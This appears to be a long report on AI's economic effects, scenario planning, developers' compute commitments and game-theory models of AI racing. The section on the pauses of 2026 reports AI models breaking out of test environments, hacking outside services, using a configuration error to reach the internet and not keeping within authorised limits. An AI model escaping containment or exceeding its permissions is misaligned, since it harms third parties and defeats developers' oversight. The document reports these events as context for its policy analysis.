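In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional forecasts to study the American economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The experts earned $100 an hour.

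Participants read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The descriptions did not specify how widely AI is adopted. Participants gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the economy both under each scenario and without assuming any of them.

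In the economists' answers below, the probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians. The long-run growth figures for the slow and moderate scenarios come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and the moderate figure for labour force participation comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
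|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| AI's share of US electricity use, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Multiplying the three growth rates forecast for 2025–2029 by their probabilities and adding the results gives an expected value of 2.47%, almost the same as the 2.5% that the economists gave directly. Some participants first gave inconsistent forecasts, and the researchers asked them to reconsider.

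The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor reported giving quite different probabilities of 3% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 49% for rapid. Applying these to the economists' growth rates raises the average only from about 2.5% to 2.9%. The blogger and the economists disagree more about the growth rates themselves. One of the blogger's forecasts for 2030 to 2050 was growth of 32% a year, about nine times the economists' highest figure in the table.

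The survey as a whole shows the same pattern. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Differences between the scenarios accounted for about 5%, so knowing how fast AI progresses would remove little of the uncertainty about growth. Individual economists' own uncertainty within a scenario accounted for 79%, disagreement between economists about what would happen in the same scenario for 16%, and disagreement over how likely the scenarios were for only 0.3%. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. It isn't conclusive, since two economists who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different kinds of AI.

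A single number in each cell therefore leaves out a wide range of possible results. For 2045–2049, the median economist's range under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7% annual growth, with a one-in-ten chance of a result below that range and the same chance of one above it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a similar range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050. A company testing a plan against rapid progress would need at least a good and a bad version of that future. Scenario sets that vary only capability, as the OECD's four main futures do, leave out most of the uncertainty that the economists reported.

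The panel also scored strategies by estimating how six government policies would change growth by 2030, both with no assumption about AI and under rapid AI progress. The economists' median estimates for the two policies with any effect were as follows.

| Policy | Added annual growth, no assumption | Added annual growth, rapid progress | Economists in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 0.3 points | 0.2 points | 55.8% |
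| Retraining for displaced workers | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 71.8% |

The AI programme does at least as well as retraining in both columns, so every rule in the previous table would rank it at least as high. Yet more economists supported retraining. They evidently cared about things other than growth, so applying a decision rule to the growth figures alone would misrepresent their views.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it (147 of 4,866). The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited, though adjusting for experience and location made little difference. The researchers also suspect that showing participants historical data pulled their forecasts towards past trends. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than these participants did, but its economic forecasts were similar.

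### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust Decision Making, the RAND method introduced earlier, uses scores to improve strategies as well as to rank them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims for better decisions, not better predictions. The release example can illustrate the steps if we replace its table of scores with a small invented model.

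Let m be the severity of misuse and c the size of the chip cut, each running from 0 (none) to 1 (the level in the original table). Wide release scores 10 − 10m − 4c, staged release scores 7 − 3m − 3c, and internal use scores 5. These formulas reproduce every score in that table. Suppose the developer counts any score below 4 as a failure.

1. **Propose strategies.** The people involved in the decision agree on the options, the outcomes that matter, the uncertainties and the model. Here they start with the three release plans.
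2. **Simulate many futures.** The computer tries every combination of m and c in steps of 0.1, which makes 121 futures. Wide release fails in 70 of them, staged release in 55 and internal use in none.
3. **Find the conditions in which each plan fails.** An algorithm looks for a short description that covers many failures and few successes. For staged release, one such description is "m and c are both at least 0.4". It covers 49 futures, and staged release fails in 43 of them. Analysts call this step scenario discovery.
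4. **Revise the plans and test them again.** The developer could add a rule to staged release: if m + c goes above 1, withdraw the model from outside users. Suppose that withdrawing at that point gives a score of 4. The revised plan then fails in none of the 121 futures, while still earning 7 under steady progress.

The original table did not show this weakness in staged release. The lowest score for staged release there was 4, because the table included an incident and a chip cut but never both together. If both happen at full strength, staged release scores 1. The table also would not have shown any benefit from the withdrawal rule, since the revised plan has the same three scores as the old one (7, 4 and 4).

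Scenario discovery starts with a plan and searches for the conditions under which it fails, so different plans get different scenarios. Planners who choose scenarios by hand pick the futures first and then test the plans in them. Wide release fails whenever m is above 0.6, regardless of chip supply, while staged release mostly fails when misuse and a chip shortage combine. Anyone with the same model and definition of failure can repeat the search and get the same scenarios, whereas workshop results can rarely be reproduced this way.

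RAND researchers used the method in an early study of climate policy. They compared doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, and a tax combined with subsidies. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures in which the model reproduced the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, and then searched for the most varied set of these. This gave 1,611 futures, whose emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combined policy was the robust choice, both by minimax regret and by a count of the futures in which regret was low.

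The withdrawal rule in step 4 is an example of an adaptive strategy, which sets out in advance what to watch for (planners call this a signpost) and what to do when it appears. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators take a similar approach by acting early and designing rules that respond quickly as conditions change. The withdrawal rule works only if the developer notices the trouble in time and can still withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do neither reliably, so an evaluator should include a delayed response among the uncertainties tested.

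The search can only find failures the model can represent. The invented model has no variable for public anger, so no number of runs would reveal that a plan fails when voters turn against AI. RAND's researchers could check their climate model against decades of data on economic growth and energy use. Nobody has a comparable record for misuse of the most capable AI models, which limits how much real release decisions can rely on such a search.

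### The case for scenario planning in AI governance

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the risk of an AI catastrophe, argues that people who work on AI policy should use scenario planning because forecasting has worked badly for them. It cites a survey in which AI experts' answers varied widely and changed with the wording of the questions, and a 2019 tournament on the prediction website Metaculus in which forecasters of AI progress narrowly beat chance. It also cites a debate about the risk of human extinction in which superforecasters and specialists argued for months and their estimates hardly converged.

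This evidence shows that AI forecasts deserve caution, but not that they are worthless. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus forecasters had an average error score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50% (a perfect score is 0). Scenario planning also depends on forecasts, because evaluators need conditional forecasts to fill in the table.

Convergence Analysis proposes building scenarios from what it calls strategic parameters, features of the world that determine which policies would work, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make that AI safe. Three values for each of these two parameters give nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through one at a time. Adding parameters quickly increases the number of scenarios. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used parameters that combine in 486 ways, so they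 assessed the law against each parameter separately. A study by Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios with the help of expert forecasts.

Considering parameters one at a time can mislead. A policymaker might prefer that powerful AI arrive in 20 years rather than five, and that safety turn out to be easy. But if safety were easy, she might prefer the shorter wait, since the benefits would come sooner with little added danger. Similarly, in the release example, staged release copes with either misuse or a chip cut alone but fails when both are severe. However, Kilian and colleagues' reduction to four scenarios relies on expert forecasts, which scenario planning was supposed to do without.

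Convergence Analysis would judge a strategy by whether it helps prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It suggests describing a few ways things could go well, which it calls theories of victory, because planning towards one outcome is easier than planning to avoid many. It adds that success has to last. A 1% annual risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century, so a strategy that held the risk at that level would look good in 2030 but probably fail within a century.

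### Do analysts who refuse probabilities only hide them?

Critics of these methods object that choosing scenarios already involves judgements about probability. A defender of the approach agreed with this objection in the comments under *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the release example, suppose the evaluator replaces the single misuse incident with two, an attack on a bank and an attack on a hospital, and gives each strategy the same score in both. With equal weights on the four futures, wide release now averages 4, staged release 4.75 and internal use 5. The top strategy changes from wide release to internal use only because the evaluator counted misuse as two futures instead of one.

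Repeating a column doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because it changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. But both depend on whether the list includes an extreme future. If the evaluator adds a future in which thieves steal the model from the developer's servers, internal use might score 0 there, because outside defenders have had no chance to prepare, while the other two strategies score 3. Under maximin, the developer would then choose staged release instead of internal use. The evaluator has to judge that theft is likely enough to include, even though she doesn't have to say how likely it is.

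Searching by computer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wide release failed in 58% of the 121 futures. If the evaluator had capped the severity of misuse at 0.5, there would have been 66 futures, and wide release would have failed in 24% of them. Both figures depend on the range of uncertainty the evaluator chose, so neither is a probability of failure.

The best reply to the objection is that these methods require much less agreement about probabilities than the standard method does, and require it later. In the original release example, wide release beats internal use on average as long as the weight on the incident is below 0.375. Someone who puts the chance of an incident at 10% and someone who puts it at 30% can both support wide release without settling their difference. Only people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.375 need to settle whether the chance is above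 or below it.

Analysts can also consider every possible way of dividing the weight among the three futures. Wide release has the highest average in about 56% of these divisions, internal use in 37% and staged release in 7%. Staged release has the highest average only when the incident has a weight above about 0.39 and steady progress has more than a third, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Treating all the divisions alike is also a judgement, so the 56%, like the earlier 58%, is not a probability.

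Convergence Analysis acknowledges that although an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, most will work in only some, so someone must decide which scenarios are more likely. It therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps identify which questions are worth forecasting. I find this position more defensible than refusing to use probabilities at all.

Such methods may also help people who disagree talk to each other. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that they can repair broken conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public, who would use several models and examine plans together. In the release example, a developer could publish its scores and the 0.375 threshold, and a regulator who thought misuse was more likely than that could challenge the release on that point. If the developer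 published only the average score of 5.33, she could not tell where they disagreed.

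## What happens to a scaling plan when chips, money or permission run short?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had together committed to spend about $1.65 trillion on compute, some of it as late as 2045. A large order helps a company when chips run short, but hurts it when there are too few customers or investors.

### How early developers have to commit

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives examples of how long the largest data centres take to build. Crusoe, a data centre builder, aimed to have 1.2 gigawatts running at its Abilene campus by 2026, two years after construction began. Meta expects its Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years and be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch's own estimate is closer to Crusoe's two years, because builders can finish a large site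 in phases. A major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years.

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has accused some companies of "YOLOing", or gambling recklessly, on such purchases. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* interpreted this as criticism of OpenAI.

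In 2026 Amodei's policy of not buying enough compute for another year of tenfold growth proved too cautious. Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had contracted, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that such compute currently costs much more than compute bought on long contracts. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), these purchases turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. That loss was about 3% of the quarter's revenue. Ordering too little gave Anthropic a poor quarter, whereas ordering too much, in Amodei's example, bankrupts the company.

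### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed its commitments in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the part that falls before 2031. OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures come mostly from investor presentations and unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cover most of them.

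| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments | $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030 | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |
| Funds held at the end of September 2026 | $132 billion in cash and short-term investments | more than $130 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |

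How binding these commitments are depends on the contract. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement, Infobae reported. The arrangement with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion, can end on 90 days' notice from March. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had disclosed by 2 November depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, so about three-quarters is firm. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under arrangements without a fixed price, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

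In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of what it owes for compute by the end of 2030. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and many can cut their usage or leave with little notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending.

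Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the second quarter, Anthropic brought in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio on $103 billion, it would need about $214 billion in revenue a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace.

OpenAI told investors in February that its compute bill would be around $600 billion, and a July presentation raised this to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The presentation projected that between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in. That is more than twice the cash it held in September, so the plan depends on money from investors and lenders.

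### A large order and a small one

The effect of a disruption depends on the size of the chip order, as an invented example shows. A developer must order either $60 billion or $30 billion of chips before it knows the demand, and it pays when they arrive. Each dollar of compute can serve two dollars of revenue.

| Compute order | Demand 80, all chips arrive | Demand 80, half the chips arrive | Demand 40, all chips arrive |
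|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 30 | −20 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

In the first column, the order of 60 could serve 120 of revenue, but customers want only 80, so the developer keeps 80 − 60 = 20. The order of 30 serves 60, so the developer keeps 30. If only half the chips arrive, the larger order provides 30 of compute, which serves 60 and leaves 30, while the smaller order provides 15 and leaves 15. If demand halves instead, the larger order loses 20 and the smaller one makes 10.

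A developer that receives an amount of compute *a* and faces demand *D* keeps min(2*a*, *D*) − *a*, which is highest when *a* is half of *D*. If demand is 80, the best amount is 40. The order of 60 is too big, so a shortage leaves the developer better off than if every chip had arrived. The order of 30 is already too small, so a shortage leaves the developer worse off.

The larger order is expensive insurance against a shortage. Even if demand could not fall, the larger order would have the higher average only if the chance of a shortage were above 40%. With a 10% chance that demand halves, that threshold rises to 48%. The smaller order is also better by minimax regret, because its largest regret is 15, against 30 for the larger.

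These results depend on payment terms and on what rivals do. If the developer paid for the whole order in advance and got no refund, both orders would leave nothing in a shortage, so the larger one would give no protection. If every developer doubled its order, suppliers would divide the same chips in the same proportions, and nobody would receive more. When the shortage ended, every developer would owe for twice as much compute.

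A developer can also buy compute late. Suppose one that ordered 30 can rent more at one and a half times the normal price. If demand is 80, it needs 10 more, which costs 15 and brings in another 20, so its profit is 35 instead of 30. At twice the normal price, it would gain nothing by renting. Anthropic bought extra compute in much the same way in the third quarter. But in a general chip shortage, a developer would struggle to rent more because its rivals would be looking for it too.

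The table also leaves out the value of training, which could use the 20 of compute that the larger order leaves spare in the first column. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to research, training and internal use. A developer that values training this highly has a reason to place the larger order even when it expects the order to lose money for a year.

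### Chips: the Iran war and a Taiwan crisis

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) analysed the effect on compute. It appeared on 10 April, two days after a ceasefire was announced, when the strait had not yet reopened. Its forecast is conditional on the strait staying closed for many more months and the war not escalating dramatically.

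| Part of the supply chain | How the war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | energy, helium | low | critically high |
| Data centres in the US | energy | low | high |
| Data centres in Europe and Asia outside the Gulf | energy | medium | medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | attacks, political risk | medium to high | medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | lost oil and gas income, caution | high | medium to high |

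Chip factories get a low rating because their electricity bills are small relative to their revenue. The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which factories use to cool silicon wafers, but chipmakers can probably outbid other buyers for the rest.

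Existing data centres in Europe and Asia would also keep running, because powering an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting it out brings in more than $15,000. Planned sites are more vulnerable, since a 10–20% rise in total cost could be enough to cancel some of them. The US produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so gas prices there stayed stable.

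Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the most important direct effect. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. Total capital spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, and most of it comes from the profits of companies such as Microsoft and Google. Developers that depend on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore more exposed to this loss than the cloud companies.

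In this scenario, the plans that do best have American sites and money from outside the Gulf. The calculation for chip factories has a wide enough margin that moderate errors would not change its conclusion. The ratings for funding and planned data centres are rougher judgements, and the writer says he is no expert on war, oil or gas. OpenAI's larger July plan fits the forecast that the war would not derail the build-out, but it doesn't show what suppliers delivered. The analysis also leaves out escalation, the case that should worry chip buyers most.

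A crisis over Taiwan would directly affect the factories that the Iran war did not. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that America's lead in AI gives China an added reason to act against the island, although they expect politics to matter more. They describe TSMC as the only company making chips at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires. TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, but for now those chips are sent to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them into finished processors. The two researchers think the US is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

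They don't estimate how many chips a blockade or invasion would cut off, or for how long. Neither CFG's invasion scenario nor the UK's Open Frontier, where conflict in East Asia restricts chips, provides those figures. In the invented example, if only a tenth of the chips arrive, the order of 60 brings 6 and the order of 30 brings 3. Ordering twice as much helps in a partial shortage but does almost nothing in a complete one.

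If chips ran short, the ones a developer had already installed would matter much more than its orders, and developers that took delivery early would do better than those that waited for a better generation. Using several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, protects a developer if one designer has trouble. It would help much less in a Taiwan crisis because TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge chips. Such a crisis would favour developers with large installed capacity, but no evidence here shows by how much or for how long.

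### Power: chips that arrive before the electricity

A delayed grid connection limits supply, but it can hurt a developer in the same way as weak demand. Suppose the developer in the example receives and pays for every chip but has electricity for only 30 of compute. The order of 60 then earns 60 and costs 60, leaving nothing, while the order of 30 runs in full and leaves 30.

Anthropic warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems, among other causes, could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune report. On 18 June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments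 Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic had pledged in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres and to use less power at peak times. That may make utilities and local residents more willing to accept its sites, but its compute commitments may not include the cost.

Who bears the loss depends on what the developer has bought. A developer that rents working capacity from a cloud company can often leave the provider to find the electricity. Anthropic has started moving away from that arrangement with a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The payments total $125.2 billion over five years. If they start when the equipment arrives rather than when the power comes on, Anthropic carries the risk of a late connection. Some of its commitments depend on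 facilities being ready, which would reduce that risk.

Plans to build in phases and pay only for working capacity should fare best. This follows from the payment terms, so it doesn't depend on any forecast. The size of the advantage is unknown because the prospectus summaries and the regulator's orders don't include the number of late sites or the length of the delays.

### Money: flat sales and a closed funding market

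OpenAI had a mild funding shock in late 2026. Hindustan Times reported that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It cut its latest funding round to $20 billion and gave investors more time to commit, according to Dina. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

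The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn about $75 billion, more than half of what it held in September. It could survive that year without new investors, but it would enter 2028 with little left to pay for the rest of its plan. OpenAI could save a little by serving fewer customers, but not on compute it must pay for whether or not it uses it.

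Anthropic is in a stronger position, but its commitments last longer. Suppose its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year until the end of 2030.

- It would take in about $289 billion over those four and a quarter years.
- Adding its $132 billion of cash and investments and the roughly $85 billion it expected from its November share sales gives about $506 billion.
- Compute commitments over the same period come to $452 billion, which leaves $54 billion for everything else.
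- Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the figures in Tom's Hardware. At that rate they would cost $55 billion and use up the remainder before Anthropic had paid any staff.

Anthropic would therefore get into trouble even if its sales only stopped growing. This is a rough test, since Anthropic could drop some of its conditional commitments and sell more shares. The test also shows that a short funding freeze is less dangerous to the company than several years of flat demand, because the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is only about half of its cash and investments.

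Weak sales would also make Anthropic's borrowing more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a deal that lets Anthropic pay for some of its leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, a chip company. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can turn into shares. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and Broadcom can then convert the notes at 85% of the market price. An evaluator who models a fall in demand but keeps borrowing costs fixed will therefore understate the damage.

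As a supplier, Broadcom would share the losses if Anthropic stopped paying for equipment under a separate $63 billion deal. It would have to cover part of the gap between the debt and the equipment's resale price, up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. A large order of specialised chips is therefore harder to undo than an equally large order of common ones.

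A funding correction favours developers with plenty of cash, later payment dates and contracts they can end. The calculation for Anthropic uses figures the company had to disclose by law, while several of the figures for OpenAI come from unnamed people, and Dina notes that The Next Web could not verify them. Suppliers' behaviour is much less certain. They might renegotiate with a large customer instead of letting it fail, but neither company has tested this yet.

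### Permission: the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

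Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing Astra's development because of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 in September.

Later that month, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside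 systems, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The pauses had little visible effect on sales. OpenAI's revenue rose by around 50% in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Sales surged after the launch of GPT-6. When growth stalled in October and November, people familiar with the matter mainly blamed the weak debut of the next model, GPT-6.2. The pauses or the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed, but the available reports aren't enough to separate these effects.

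OpenAI used a large amount of computing power to have AI agents search for ways out of its training environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It also decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it has better safeguards, which probably makes some tasks harder to train for. The article gives no figures for the computing power used or the effect on training.

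A developer still has to pay for compute during a pause. Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX's AI unit will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If Anthropic left all of that capacity idle for 11 days, it would waste about $1.1 billion. But a developer can move some of its compute to other work. In the invented example, the developer has 60 of compute, uses half for training, and earns 60 from customers whose demand would bring in 80. If it stops training, it can move 10 of compute to those customers and earn the full 80, so the pause raises its short-term income by 20. A developer that already meets all its demand would gain nothing from the switch.

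A ban on releasing or selling a model is much worse for a large buyer. The developer loses revenue while its bills stay the same, as when demand falls. Developers with smaller binding orders, or with older models that still sell well, would cope better.

The evidence on training pauses is thin because it comes from short stoppages that the companies chose and could end when they were ready. OpenAI's pause was too small a loss to show up in its quarterly sales, but planners can't infer from that what a six-month halt ordered by a government would do. During such a halt, Anthropic would owe about $35 billion for compute at the coming year's rate, which it could pay from its cash. Losing ground to a rival that did not have to stop might hurt it more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants any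 slowdown measure beyond outside evaluators to cover the whole industry.

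## What do models and written scenarios say about racing, slowing and staged release?

The tables in earlier sections hold each future fixed while the strategy varies. That works for a chip shortage, which happens regardless of what one developer has ordered, but not for competitors, who may slow down, carry on or speed up in response to the developer's choice. Economists handle this with game theory, which works out what each player would do given what the others do. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own. Several economists published models of the AI race in 2026, and other groups wrote stories in which companies or governments choose between racing and slowing.

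### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first and winning the prize, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the industry moves faster and catastrophe becomes more likely.

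The researchers also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

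In an invented example, two firms each choose whether to race or stop. The winner gets 100, and if both race, each has an equal chance of winning. In a catastrophe, neither firm gets the prize and each loses 60, even if it stopped. The risk of catastrophe is 50% if both race and 40% if only one does. The table gives one firm's expected result.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race | −5 | 36 |
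| Stop | −24 | 0 |

Racing gives the better result in both columns, so both firms race and each expects to lose 5. If both stopped, neither would lose anything. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

We can find the critical number of firms by holding the risk at 30% and adding firms until each one's expected payoff turns negative. With three firms, each expects 0.7 × 33.3 − 0.3 × 60, or about 5. With four, each expects −0.5. The Chicago model reaches that point with fewer firms, because its risk also rises as firms enter.

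The result depends on the assumption that a firm cannot protect itself by leaving the race. In the example, a firm facing a racing rival would do better to stop only if its exit cut the risk from 50% to below about 8%. A firm causing most of the danger might reduce the risk that much by leaving, but one of several similar firms would not. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which models the same trap, therefore proposes making developers liable for enough of the damage that waiting becomes worthwhile again.

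The Chicago researchers also looked at policies that limit resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on compute could therefore increase the risk in a market of two or three developers.

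### Do rivals slow down when one firm does?

In the Chicago model, if one firm credibly commits to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. Competitors slow down because they need less speed to keep the same chance of winning against a slower rival. A promise the firm could quietly break would not have this effect, since rivals would expect it to return to full speed.

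Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic. The model follows three laboratories from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research. When all three race, that share is half, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule setting the same share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1%. If only one lab adopted that share, its rivals would slow part of the way and the industry would get only part of the benefit. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided, and that they might not slow at all.

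With Gan's numbers, the months T that a lab needs at research share x satisfy

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x).

Halving capability research's share of compute to 25% delays the finish only from 18 to 22 months, because installed compute doubles every six months and a slower lab reaches each stage with more chips. The common rule takes 69 months, which by the same formula requires a share of about 0.06%. That would nearly ban capability research for years while chips accumulate. Few people who call for a slower pace have proposed a limit this strict.

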